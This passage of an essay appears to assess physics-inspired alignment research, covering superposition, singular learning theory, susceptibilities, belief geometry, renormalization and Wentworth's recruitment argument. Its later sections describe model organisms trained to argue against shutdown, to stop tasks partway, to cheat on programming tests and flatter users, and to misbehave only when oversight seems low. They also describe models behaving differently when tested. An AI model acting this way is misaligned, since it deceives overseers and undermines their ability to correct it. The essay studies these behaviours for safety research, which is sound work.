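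Three of the habits that misled physicists elsewhere appear here too. Levitt's group called the steady slowing of growth a universal property of outbreaks. They suggested that unseen infections might explain it, but people staying at home also slows an epidemic, and the two causes can't be told apart from the shape of the curve. Levitt also told The Stanford Daily that one of his first steps was "probably out of ignorance". His early success in China shows why such forecasts can be persuasive, but one correct forecast of a single wave under a very strict lockdown was little evidence of what would happen in countries where people would later start meeting again.

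### The pivot penalty

All of these cases are famous. *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, which Ryan Hill, Dashun Wang, Benjamin Jones and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, also covers ordinary researchers. It analyses nearly 26 million papers from 1970 to 2020 and about 1.7 million US patents.

To measure how far a researcher had moved, they compared the journals cited in a new paper with those cited in the researcher's earlier papers. The measure is 0 if the mix of journals is the same and 1 if there is no overlap. A researcher whose references were split evenly between journals A and B, and are now split evenly between A and C, scores 0.5. For patents, they used technology classes instead of journals.

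A paper counted as a hit if it was among the 5 per cent most cited in its field and year. Of the papers with the smallest moves, 7.4 per cent were hits, compared with only 2.2 per cent of those with the largest. This decline appeared in nearly every field and has grown over the decades. It also appeared when outside events drove researchers away from a topic, such as the retraction of a paper they had relied on, or drew them to a new one, as COVID-19 did. These events make it harder to argue that researchers move only when their work is already going badly.

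In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (Evaluator 1, 2025), an anonymous reviewer of an earlier version praised the data but thought the paper neglected the benefits of moving. The reviewer suggested other explanations for its findings, such as the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer, and questioned the use of journals instead of fields.

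Measuring a move by the journals a researcher cites is a serious limitation for physicists. By this measure, an econophysicist who writes about share prices but cites mostly *Physica A* has hardly moved, while Newman, who read the sociologists and cited them, moved further. The study therefore can't show whether physicists do better or worse than other newcomers, and it may record those who read the host field's literature as having moved further. Citation counts also don't show whether a paper is right, since Bak's sandpile papers were cited often.

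Some evidence points the other way. *Become a better you* (2021) followed more than 14,000 authors in physics and found that those who changed direction most were the most likely to raise the impact of their work. But most of these moves were within physics, and people whose change of direction failed badly may have stopped publishing and dropped out of the data.

*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) looks at an earlier stage, applications to doctoral programmes. Applicants from another discipline were less likely to get in, and those who enrolled were less likely to graduate and no more likely to have exceptional impact. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline removed about three quarters of the disadvantage in admissions. The evidence for this is only suggestive, but the finding fits Osterhout's advice that Rashevsky should find a competent biologist.

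Prejudice among referees probably isn't the whole explanation. *Evaluating interdisciplinary research* reports that journals and reviewers don't consistently reward or punish interdisciplinary work, and that the effects are modest either way.

### Other explanations

Perhaps physicists' habits matter less than the data in the field they enter. The best results came from fields where data were plentiful or easy to produce, such as phage plaques, share trades and training runs. Good data helped but didn't guarantee good work. Physicists had huge maps of networks and still judged power laws by eye. Data also don't explain every difference in quality, since Brenner had much the same few protein sequences as the other code theorists. Data seem to matter most because they let other people find mistakes.

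Timing matters too. Delbrück began studying phage when almost nobody else was working on it, whereas the physicists who took up social networks arrived after sixty years of sociology. But Rashevsky entered biology in the same decade as Delbrück, also with Rockefeller money, and had a very different career. He and Delbrück worked on different problems and used different methods, so comparing them is suggestive at best.

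Talent is a weaker explanation of why some projects succeeded and others failed, because the same people had both successes and failures. Crick helped invent the comma-free code, which turned out to be wrong, and also correctly proposed the adaptors. Talent may still explain who became well known enough to be discussed.

The bias from selecting famous cases is harder to correct. Imagine that 1,000 physicists enter a new field, that 900 of them study its literature and 100 do not, and that 1 per cent of each group becomes famous for a success. Reading makes no difference in this example, but a historian who looked only at the ten famous successes would find that nine had read the literature, and might conclude that reading helped. To know whether a habit helps, one also has to count the people who had it and achieved nothing memorable, and histories rarely mention them.

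Famous failures have the opposite bias. Few people write critiques of a physicist's small, sensible claim that turned out to be wrong, so the well-known failures tend to involve large claims, which probably makes physicists look more arrogant than they are. Comparisons within a single case, such as Crick's two ideas or the rival theories tested on the Tokyo data, are less biased because the people, the field and the period are nearly the same. They give the strongest evidence for relying on decisive experiments and against trusting elegance. There is much weaker evidence that reading the host field's literature makes a newcomer's theory more likely to be right, though doing so would have kept several physicists from announcing what researchers there already knew.

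## Physics-based research programmes in AI alignment

Physicists who work on AI alignment mostly study what happens inside a trained network. Two models that pass the same tests may have learned different rules and may behave differently in untested situations. Interpretability research tries to find out which rule a model has learned. The organisations Timaeus, Simplex and PIBBSS have each promoted a way of doing this that borrows from physics or its mathematics. A toy model from 2022 had already shaped the field when they entered it.

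### The toy model of superposition

Researchers kept finding neurons that responded to several unrelated concepts, which made neural networks harder to interpret than if each neuron stood for one. In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic offered an explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition*. His colleagues on the paper included Kaplan, McCandlish and Amodei, who had worked on the scaling laws.

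Their small network has to compress a list of features (properties of the input, most of which are usually absent) into fewer dimensions and then recover the list. The simplest case has two features and one dimension. The network can store only one feature, or it can store both, one as positive numbers and the other as negative numbers. Suppose each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other, and takes a random value between 0 and 1 when present.

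- If the network keeps one feature and always guesses the average for the other, its average squared error is p/3 − p²/4.
- If the two features share the dimension, the network makes an error only when both are present and partly cancel. The average squared error is then p²/3.

At p = 5 per cent these errors are about 0.016 and 0.0008, so sharing reduces the error nearly twentyfold. Above p = 4/7, sharing is no longer better. Elhage's group called this sharing "superposition" and drew phase diagrams with a feature's rarity on one axis and its importance on the other. Sharp boundaries separated features that the network ignored, features that shared a dimension and features that had their own dimension. With five rare features and two dimensions, the network placed the features at the corners of a pentagon.

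If real networks also store more concepts than they have neurons, researchers have to look for patterns across many neurons at once. They did this with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a model's activity as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary. In 2024 Anthropic extracted millions of entries from one of its Claude models, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. A year later Google DeepMind's interpretability team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders after simpler methods did better at detecting harmful requests.

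In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that individual neurons are mostly understandable after all. Cammarata estimated that, counting positive and negative activity separately, roughly 90 per cent of the neurons in one open language model have one main job. In November Anthropic researchers reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability* that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

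These findings weaken one of the main reasons for building dictionaries, but they count less against the toy model itself. In the model's simplest kind of sharing, one feature uses the positive side of a dimension and another uses the negative side, and Cammarata's count would treat each side as representing a single concept. Sharing also helps only when features rarely occur together, so even a shared neuron should rarely signal two concepts at once. Even if a network's neurons don't mix concepts, concepts might still share dimensions in the channel that carries information between its layers. The toy model showed that a network could behave this way, but many people too readily assumed that large networks do.

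### Singular learning theory and the complexity of a solution

Timaeus has applied singular learning theory to alignment. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed the theory for statistical models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions, as happens in neural networks.

Its central quantity, the local learning coefficient λ, measures how precisely a solution's parameters need to be set. Near a trained network, the volume of parameter settings whose loss is within a small amount ε of the network's own shrinks roughly as ε^λ as ε approaches zero.

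- If the extra loss is u² + v², the region is a disc with area πε, so λ = 1.
- If the extra loss is (u + v)², raising u and lowering v by the same amount changes nothing. The region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ = 1/2.

If every parameter matters separately, λ is half the number of parameters. Any slack between them lowers it, so a solution with a low λ is simpler in this sense. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, explain what follows for a Bayesian learner, which weighs every possible setting by how well it predicts the data. After n training examples, and apart from smaller terms, it prefers the solution with the lowest value of

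n × loss + λ × ln n.

Suppose a complex solution's loss is 0.001 lower than a simple one's, but its λ is 5 higher. The learner favours the simple solution until it has seen about 55,000 examples, then switches to the complex one. Freezing involves a similar trade-off, between low energy and the number of ways the molecules can be arranged.

Developers, however, train networks by gradient descent, which adjusts a single setting of the network's parameters step by step rather than weighing all possible settings. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls it "a central open question" whether the theory also predicts which solutions gradient descent selects.

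### Susceptibilities

In physics, a susceptibility measures how strongly a system responds to a small push, such as how much a material's magnetisation changes in a weak magnetic field. *Structural Inference* (2025) introduced a version for neural networks and tried it on a model with 3 million parameters. Here the push is a small change in the training data, and the response is a change in some quantity of interest, such as the loss on a test:

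susceptibility = −covariance(quantity of interest, loss on one example − average loss).

Researchers can estimate how a training example affects a test result without retraining the network once per example. They sample many slightly altered copies of the trained network. If the copies that do worse on a particular training example also do worse on the test, giving that example more weight should improve the test result.

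*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) used susceptibilities to find 510 interpretable clusters of text patterns in a model with 14 million parameters. Of these, 50.8 per cent matched features that sparse autoencoders had found. It is encouraging that two rather different methods agree so often, but we can't infer from this how far to trust the unmatched clusters.

Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to influence which rule a network learns. Their transformers had to judge whether strings of brackets were correctly nested. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order. A network could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by checking that the two numbers were equal. Wang and Murfet looked for strings with very different susceptibilities under the two rules, added more like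 them, and trained 100 new networks on each version of the data.

| Training data | Average accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% |
| With strings meant to make nesting more complex | 0.4% |
| With strings meant to make counting more complex | 49.7% |

A network that only counts gets the omitted strings wrong, so all 100 networks in the second row had learned to count. As intended, the added strings had raised λ for the nesting rule and hardly changed it for counting. The other intervention also pushed the networks in the right direction, but in an unintended way, by lowering λ for both rules, and more for nesting.

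This is a good controlled demonstration that training data can select a hidden rule, which is close to the central problem in alignment. It is weaker evidence for the underlying theory, because one might have guessed without calculating λ that the strings used to favour counting would reward a network for it. Those strings were nearly nested but had two extra closing brackets.

### A biased reward model

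*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) applied the method to a practical problem with reward models. A reward model scores answers, and developers use its scores to train a language model towards answers that people prefer. Reward models tend to favour long and heavily formatted answers, even when these are wrong.

The team trained a reward model with 9 billion parameters on 74,508 pairs of better and worse answers, estimated each pair's susceptibilities, changed the pairs' weights and retrained the model. In one version they set a target for each of three difficulty levels, and in another they also separated five subject areas, which made fifteen targets. In their main benchmark, the better answer is longer or more elaborate on the easy questions and plainer on the hard ones.

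| Accuracy | Original | Three targets | Fifteen targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% | 82.0% |
| Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% | 71.2% |
| Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% | 52.6% |
| Overall | 66.9% | 66.4% | 68.6% |
| Second benchmark | 77.4% | 76.0% | 73.1% |

Some loss on easy questions was to be expected, because the bias had been helping there. But the three-target version also reduced accuracy from 96 to 52 per cent on easy safety questions that a model should answer.

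Each training pair had its own weight, so the team could look for the cause of the damage on the safety questions. They suspected 2,112 pairs in which the worse answer was a short refusal and the better one was more than twice as long. The method had sharply reduced the weight of these pairs, apparently in part because it was penalising length. When the team restored the pairs' normal weights and retrained, about two thirds of the damage disappeared and the gain on hard questions remained. I think this diagnosis is the programme's best applied result, because retraining could easily have shown it to be wrong.

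The accuracy figures need more caution. The main benchmark supplied both the targets and the score, and the team consulted the second benchmark when choosing settings. The changes in weight were also far too large for the theory, which covers small changes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method's success at this strength is an empirical finding and doesn't follow from the theory. Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 GPU-hours, while a rival method that needs no retraining has a reported gain of 13.2 points on hard questions with a different model. The new weights worked about as well on larger and smaller models of the same family, but produced a gain of only 2.8 points on a model from another family.

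### Checking the measurements

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, compared the theory's estimates with an independent account of how a model works. They disabled the 144 components of Pythia-1B, an open language model, one at a time to see how much each mattered for matching brackets, then checked whether estimates of λ ranked the components in the same order. The rank correlation was 0.64 on artificial strings of brackets but only 0.16 on natural text containing brackets, although they had not mapped the model's mechanism on natural text.

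They also found that the standard way of sampling altered copies moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it was no longer measuring the neighbourhood of the trained network. When Ji and colleagues kept the samples close enough, the estimates almost exactly matched what the ordinary curvature of the loss would give. Statisticians have long used curvature, so it isn't clear what the more elaborate theory adds in such cases. *Structural Inference* had already named sampling quality as its main limitation.

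Funders have backed the people involved. In June, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that researchers from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute had formed a non-profit called Sequent. It soon changed its name to Resolution. *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* explains that the name refers partly to the resolution of singularities, a technique from geometry that Watanabe's theory relies on. Resolution's main grant was $160 million from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy (*Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*). Resolution works on several approaches, so the grant is only weak evidence about this one.

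### Computational mechanics and the geometry of belief

The neuroscientist Adam Shai and the physicist Paul Riechers founded Simplex, which starts from the data a network learns to predict. It uses computational mechanics, a theory of what an observer must keep track of to predict a process as well as possible. The physicist James Crutchfield developed the theory with several colleagues, including Shalizi, who later criticised much other work by physicists.

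Suppose a process emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and repeats these three steps forever. An observer knows this rule but doesn't know which step comes next, so starts by giving each step a probability of 1/3. If the first digit is 0, it was either the fixed 0, which had a probability of 1/3, or a random digit that happened to be 0, which had a probability of 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The fixed 0 is twice as likely, so the observer now gives a probability of 2/3 that the fixed 1 comes next and 1/3 that the fixed 0 does. Continuing in this way gives seven possible beliefs, including the initial one.

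| Digits seen | Fixed 0 is next | Fixed 1 is next | Random digit is next | Chance that the next digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The three probabilities in each belief add up to 1, so every belief is a point in a triangle with one corner for each step. Three of the beliefs give the same odds for the next digit but different predictions about later digits, so a good predictor has to distinguish them. Simplex hypothesizes that a trained transformer contains this arrangement of points somewhere in its internal activity.

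Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested the hypothesis on another three-state process, for which the possible beliefs about its state are infinite in number and form a fractal inside the triangle. They trained a small transformer on the process's output and recorded the 64 numbers in its final layer for every possible input. They then fitted a linear map from those numbers to the triangle, to match the calculated beliefs as closely as possible, and the resulting points formed the fractal.

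A fit with 64 inputs might find a pattern that isn't there, so the researchers tested for this. They fitted the map on 20 per cent of the data, and the fractal still appeared in the other 80 per cent. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, every point collapsed to the centre of the triangle. The fractal was also absent at the start of training and emerged gradually.

Another process emits two random digits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. An observer can hold 36 possible beliefs about the process's state, many of which give the same odds for the next digit. Distances between points in the network closely matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) but matched differences in next-digit odds much less well (R² = 0.31). The whole arrangement appeared only when the group combined all the layers.

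This was a demanding test, because the theory fixed a complicated shape in advance and left only a linear map to adjust. The main gap, which Shai and colleagues acknowledge, is that finding beliefs in a network doesn't show how the network updates or uses them. In 2025 Mateusz Piotrowski, working with Shai, Riechers and Daniel Filan, narrowed that gap for small transformers. They worked out how attention, which handles all the earlier tokens at once, could approximate the updates, and used this to predict details of the trained networks.

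This work is relevant to safety because researchers might one day read what a model has inferred about its situation, such as who is using it, and compare this with its output. That is a long way off. The processes in the 2024 experiments had three to five states and vocabularies of two or three tokens. Natural language would need more states than a model has dimensions, so the model would have to compress its beliefs, and nobody can calculate what the correct beliefs would be.

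### Renormalization

Renormalization is physicists' name for the repeated averaging that explains universality. Ising's line of arrows is the simplest example. If neighbouring arrows have a correlation of 0.9, removing every second arrow leaves new neighbours with a correlation of 0.9² = 0.81. Repeating the step gives 0.66, 0.43 and 0.19. From far enough away, the arrows look random however strongly neighbours agree, which is why Ising found no phase transition on a line.

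PIBBSS, an organisation that brings researchers from other sciences into AI safety, has promoted renormalization as a way to interpret neural networks. The first difficulty is deciding what to average. In a magnet, nearby atoms belong together, but a network has no obvious equivalent of distance, and attention can link the first word of a text directly to the last. The programme has considered three candidates:

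- the training data, where fine details might give way to broader patterns;
- the network's activity on a given input, which researchers might replace with a few summary variables;
- the learning process, in which a random network gradually acquires structure.

The programme also distinguishes what a network does to its data from what a researcher does to the network to understand it. A sparse autoencoder could count as a crude version of what the researcher does. Researchers disagree about the direction of the averaging. Layers may discard details that a task doesn't need, but training also seems to add detail to a rough first picture.

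The firmest results concern idealised networks. The outputs of an extremely wide random network follow a normal distribution. In 2022 Daniel Roberts, Sho Yaida and Boris Hanin calculated how networks of finite width depart from it, and the departure depends mainly on the ratio of depth to width. Related work has helped with training deep networks. If each layer shrinks a signal by 10 per cent, only half a per cent remains after 50 layers, and if each layer amplifies it by 10 per cent, it grows more than a hundredfold. In 2018 Lechao Xiao and colleagues chose starting weights at the boundary between these two cases and trained a network with 10,000 layers.

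These successes are about making networks trainable, and they came before the alignment programme. Using renormalization for interpretability is still mostly a plan. Its supporters hope to show that something like deception belongs to a coarse scale, so that a monitor could detect it without tracking every detail. They accept that deception may not separate from the details so neatly. A fair early test would be whether a renormalization-based method finds features that sparse autoencoders miss and that change a model's behaviour when altered.

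### Two claims of phase transitions in misbehaviour

In 2025 researchers discovered emergent misalignment, in which a language model trained further on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, sometimes begins to give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. In *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs* (2025), Julian Arnold and Niels Lörch studied how suddenly this happens.

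They followed a model through such training and measured how much the distribution of its answers changed from one stage to the next. They then defined order parameters in plain English, such as whether an answer is aligned with human values or how wordy it is, and had another language model label the answers accordingly. Each label depends only on the answer, so the distribution of labels can't change more than the distribution of answers. To use made-up numbers, if the answers change by 0.5 on some scale and the alignment labels change by 0.1, alignment captures 20 per cent of the transition. This helps researchers avoid treating every change in a model's style as a change in its values.

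They also found that the behaviour changed later in training than the peak in the gradient norm would suggest. The gradient norm is a common measure of how strongly training is pushing on the parameters, and a developer who watched only that would get the timing wrong. "Phase transition" here means a rapid change in one finite model, which is looser than Kadanoff's definition, and the results depend on the judge. But Arnold and Lörch measured a stated quantity as training progressed, and others can repeat the measurement.

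Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, makes a much broader claim, using 63 models from 16 families. Amin argues that better reasoning comes with less truthfulness in models below a critical size, and that the two improve together above it. The main evidence is a correlation of −0.989 between two benchmark scores in eight Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. One benchmark tests whether a model can pick a sensible continuation of a text, and the other tests whether it avoids common misconceptions, so a low score on the second doesn't mean that a model is lying.

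The correlation could be this strong just because both scores change steadily with model size. If one score rises steadily across eight models and the other falls steadily, their correlation will be close to −1 even if neither affects the other. The numbers from 1 to 8, for example, have a correlation of 0.976 with their squares. Amin's significance test shuffles the scores, which destroys both trends, so it can't rule out this explanation. Amin reports no correlation that controls for size. The paper does compare changes between neighbouring sizes, but the ratio of those changes is also negative whenever one score rises and the other falls.

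The critical size is poorly determined too. Amin puts it at 3.5 billion parameters for Pythia, with an interval from 2.9 to 13.4 billion. Only two of the eight models have more than 2.9 billion parameters, and the interval extends beyond the size of the largest. Those two models are also above the supposed critical size, yet the correlation meant to describe models below it includes them.

The estimates range from 0.12 to 7 billion parameters across model families. Amin says a family of at least five models spanning 0.1 to 10 billion parameters with no change of sign would weaken the claim. Qwen3 looks close to such a case, with five models and no change of sign, but Amin attributes the lack of change to better training data. The paper also presents a model called OLMo as independent confirmation of the boundary, although Amin used OLMo's scores to calibrate that boundary.

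Amin acknowledges several weaknesses. Other researchers had already reported that truthfulness scores can fall and then rise as models grow. The comparison between two generations of Qwen can't separate the effect of data from other changes in training. Dividing both scores by the width of the network turns the correlation positive, but Amin warns that dividing by a shared, growing number can create a correlation by itself. Two scores that never changed would be perfectly correlated after this division.

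Amin also claims more for an experiment on steering models than its measurements support. According to the abstract, adding a "truth direction" to a small model's activity "corrects 60% of misaligned outputs". The figure is the share of prompts on which the output changed. Amin says that every change was an improvement, but one of the paper's two examples is hardly a correction. The prompt began with the premises that all birds can fly and that penguins are birds. The original model wrote about a trade agreement with Canada, and the altered one wrote that "the Antarctic is a paradise for penguins". The second answer is more relevant, but neither draws the conclusion that penguins can fly.

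## Choosing an alignment research agenda with this record in view

Some alignment researchers think their field needs many more physicists. John Wentworth, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, made a widely read case for this in *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024). He compares most of the field to the drunk in the old joke who lost his keys in the park but looks under a streetlight because the light is there.

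### Wentworth's argument

Selection is the largest part of his explanation. Suppose two hypothetical researchers, Alice and Bob, are new to the field. Alice works on how to get a model to reveal what it knows when people can't check its answers. After a few months she correctly sees that she is making no progress, and moves to governance. Bob works on debate, in which models argue and a person judges them, and gets some small results. He stays and funders keep paying him, whether or not his results will matter for more powerful systems. If this happens across a field, most of the people left are working on easy problems.

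Wentworth also thinks that newcomers flinch from hard problems. For example, someone may notice that a capable AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. They see no way to start on that problem, so they return to an easier one and find a reason for doing so.

In his experience, physicists tend to see a way to approach the problem at once. He thought the work required roughly the skill of a physics postdoc, and that a doctorate in machine learning usually doesn't provide it. He wanted the field to recruit such people, but to have them form a mostly separate community so that the field's habits would not pull them towards easy problems too.

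He explained in the comments that he values physicists mainly for how much applied mathematics they know. They notice that a hard problem resembles a familiar one and borrow the tools. This worked in some of the earlier cases and not in others, so finding an approach quickly is little evidence that it will succeed. Physicists did borrow the mathematics of spin glasses to calculate how much a Hopfield network can store. But Gamow also proposed a solution to the genetic code within months of the discovery of the double helix, and the biochemists who cracked it used none of his codes.

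The selection argument is stronger, but it applies to physicists too. They wrote many papers on the minority game, probably because it kept yielding new results, whether or not those results helped explain markets.

### The replies

Much of the disagreement was about whether working on easy problems is a mistake. One commenter, who later scored the essay −4 in a review of the year's posts, argued that people solve hard problems by simplifying them or solving a part first. On this view, tractability is a good reason to choose a problem if the problem is also relevant. Theorists' lists of the hard problems differ, so someone who refuses to change direction may spend years on the wrong problem.

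Delbrück's career supports this reply. He chose phage largely because the experiments were simple, which by Wentworth's standard looks like searching under a streetlight. The choice worked because phage genes turned out to be made of the same material as the genes of other organisms.

Another reviewer gave the essay +4 and found the account of flinching insightful, but thought researchers with good taste can also do great work by following their curiosity.

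The researcher Leo Gao replied that most work in every field is poor, but that a few people do good work anyway. Wentworth answered that alignment's problem is that its *most* popular work is poor. Gao then pointed out that popularity had long been a bad guide in research on making AI more capable, where almost nobody noticed the 2020 scaling-law paper when it came out. Gao thought interpretability might likewise prove important, or might be a dead end. Wentworth largely agreed, and thought interpretability might be on track if the field had about ten times as long as it seemed to have.

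Others doubted that the hard parts need a physicist's skills. One commenter thought they need someone who can create new concepts and stay confused for years without publishable results, as Einstein did before special relativity. Another, who had tried recruiting mathematics olympiad medallists and students from the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, said that the motivated people succeeded in the long run, not those at the top of the class. This is only one recruiter's experience, but Wentworth's evidence was also personal.

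His account of who already works in the field was less well supported. He blamed student clubs for filling it with ordinary undergraduates, but MATS, a large training programme for alignment researchers, replied that undergraduates made up only about 20 per cent of its recent participants.

Wentworth praised the people at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, as the kind of researchers he wanted. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped organise it, was flattered but ambivalent. He agreed that theory is neglected and may prove crucial, but he defended much of the work that Wentworth dismissed, including sparse autoencoders and debate, and thought that blanket dismissals would make theoretical research harder to promote. He also shared a comment from Adam Shai, the co-founder of Simplex, who thought that people who disagree with the mainstream have to show that their own approach does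 better.

In a discussion under *What just happened*, a retrospective on the alignment field, one commenter suspected that intelligence is too complicated for physics-like theories. Someone replied that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or life before Darwin, and that a messy subject is hard to tell from one that nobody understands yet. That is true, but Newton and Darwin are famous because they succeeded. Supporters of the comma-free code could have made the same argument in 1957, and their theory turned out to be wrong.

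### Should physicists work apart?

A separate community can protect unfashionable work. Rashevsky's journal published McCulloch and Pitts, and the phage group had its own summer course and norms. Delbrück also did better working on a neglected virus than he would have among Morgan's fly geneticists.

But separation can also cut researchers off from critics. Rashevsky published his own papers without the usual review, and for years physicists who studied social networks rarely cited sociologists. Distance from biochemistry hurt even the phage group, which neglected Avery's evidence about DNA.

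The phage group is the best precedent for Wentworth's proposal, but it was rather different from what he proposed. It was a mix of physicists and other scientists with unusual standards, and they criticised one another severely.

Alignment has its own cautionary example in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which pioneered mathematical work on alignment, largely outside academic machine learning. Vanessa Kosoy, a theorist whom MIRI once supported, credits it with important progress but says it suffered from being an echo chamber and, out of hubris, engaged too little with earlier research. She shares many of Wentworth's worries about the field, so her criticism is harder to dismiss as hostility to theory.

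Physicists could hold their own meetings and still send their papers to interpretability researchers for review. Each project could also include someone who trains models for a living and can point out false assumptions early.

### Which models to share

Model organisms of misalignment are alignment's closest equivalent to the standard phages. Researchers train these models, usually small ones, to misbehave in a known way, then study the behaviour or test whether a method can detect it.

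*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes five model organisms, all built on the same open 8-billion-parameter model. One argues against shutting down or replacing an AI system. Another completes 25 to 60 per cent of a list of tasks and then stops. Each misbehaves only when its instructions suggest that oversight is low. Each also has a control trained on the same prompts to answer them well. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses four kinds of organism, including one that cheats on programming tests and one that confirms users' mistakes.

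The controls serve the same purpose as Luria's ten samples from a single culture, which showed how much his counts varied through sampling alone. The hidden triggers matter because studying only models that misbehave openly would miss misbehavior that appears only when triggered. Delbrück's group had a similar problem, since the phages they agreed to study all killed their hosts and so could not reveal viruses that lie dormant.

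Phages came from nature, but researchers train the misbehaviour into a model organism, and their training method affects the results. Interpretability "strongly depends on training methodology", according to the subtitle of *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026). *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports traces of the finetuning in 33 organisms, built on models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. These traces were much stronger than those of ordinary chat training, so a detection method that works on these organisms may fail on a model that developed the same behaviour by accident.

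Training can also damage a model's other abilities. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 80 small models that followed a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. On scales where the original model scores 100 per cent, they scored 86 per cent for conversation quality and 47 per cent for how natural their reasoning looked. The paper also reviewed eleven earlier studies. All had reported how often the trained behaviour appeared, but none had fully reported whether the model could still hold a normal conversation.

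Researchers don't yet agree on the remedy. The 2025 paper advises mixing in as much unrelated training data as possible. Wang and colleagues found that adding ordinary conversations can do damage of its own. They prefer to train on pairs of better and worse answers, and then to average the result with the original model:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × organism's weights.

At q = 1 the organism is unchanged. A smaller q makes it more like a normal model but may weaken the behaviour.

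An agreement like the phage group's should name particular model files, since two laboratories that both study "sycophancy" may be using quite different model organisms. Copying a file exactly is easier than keeping a virus stock pure. The shared set should include at least two training methods for each behaviour, so that researchers can see which findings depend on the method. Delbrück's fungus was a poor stand-in for an animal, so the set should also include some misbehaviour that nobody installed on purpose, to check how closely the model organisms resemble the real problem.

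### What to read first

It makes sense for a newcomer to start with the work closest to the planned claim, especially its known failures. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, a 2025 list of open problems, is useful for this. A physicist who hopes to find a "truth direction" inside a model will learn from it that several groups published work between 2022 and 2024 on how models represent truth. One of the listed problems is to determine when their methods work, particularly on models that have learned to give untruthful answers. The list also includes a warning that detectors built on artificial examples may fail on a model's actual outputs.

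These warnings each suggest an experiment and help identify the simpler method that a new theory has to outperform. For instance, someone who proposes a detector based on renormalization should compare it with a simple classifier trained on the same internal activity. If the detector only matches the classifier, the theory's extra mathematics is not yet justified.

### A test that could sink a law

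The same study of training methods reports a regularity that someone could easily turn into a law. Wang and colleagues examined 19 organisms from the *Lottery* project, whose researchers had installed three harmless quirks, each by up to seven methods. They looked for the quirks with the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activity directly into words. The lens worked better on organisms that scored higher on a broad general-knowledge exam, with a correlation of 0.76.

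They present this only as a correlation. Suppose a physicist restates it as a law that damaging a model's general ability makes its hidden behaviour harder to read.

A simpler explanation is that the quirks differ. One quirk might be easy to install without damage and also easy to spot, because it involves distinctive words. With 18 organisms, six for each of three quirks, one quirk's organisms might rank lowest on both measures, another's in the middle, and the third's highest. The rank correlation would then be about 0.89 on average, even if the order within each quirk were random.

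The car-buying models are partial evidence against this objection. When the team retrained them by a different method, each kept its hidden rule, and the lens improved most on the models whose general ability improved most. But the new method may have changed other things that affect how well the lens works.

A better test would change ability and as little else as possible:

1. Install 20 new quirks, one at a time, in the same base model, and make two copies of each organism.
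2. Train one copy further on scrambled text until its exam score falls by five points. Train the other for just as long on ordinary text.
3. Check that both copies still show the quirk equally often, and replace any pair that fails this check before using the lens.
4. Apply the lens to both copies, and have someone who doesn't know which is which score how clearly the quirk appears.

The physicist must also say how general the law is. Suppose the physicist claims that damage makes the quirk harder to read in at least nine cases out of ten. If that is true, there is only about a 1 per cent chance that the damaged copy will be harder to read in 14 or fewer of the 20 pairs. If damage makes no difference, there is about a 2 per cent chance that the damaged copy will be harder to read in 15 or more. The physicist can therefore say in advance that a result of 14 or fewer will refute the law. If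 the result is 15 or more, the law has not been refuted for this base model and is worth testing on a larger one.

### Where the comparison with earlier fields is weak

Phages change slowly enough for laboratories to compare results across decades, but AI companies replace their models within months, so a law may stop holding before anyone has tested it properly. Training loss, for example, became a worse guide to ability once companies relied more on reinforcement learning. Researchers can at least build another model and try again, so they should repeat important tests on each new generation.

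A model may also behave differently when someone tests it. Anthropic asks what would justify releasing a model that could do great harm but generally avoids it in controlled settings. The nearest historical parallel is the El Farol problem, where people's forecasts of a bar's attendance change the attendance, but nobody is trying to fool the forecaster. Passing a test is therefore weaker evidence in alignment than it was in phage research, where Luria's bacteria couldn't tell they were being tested. This is one reason to examine the model's internals as well.

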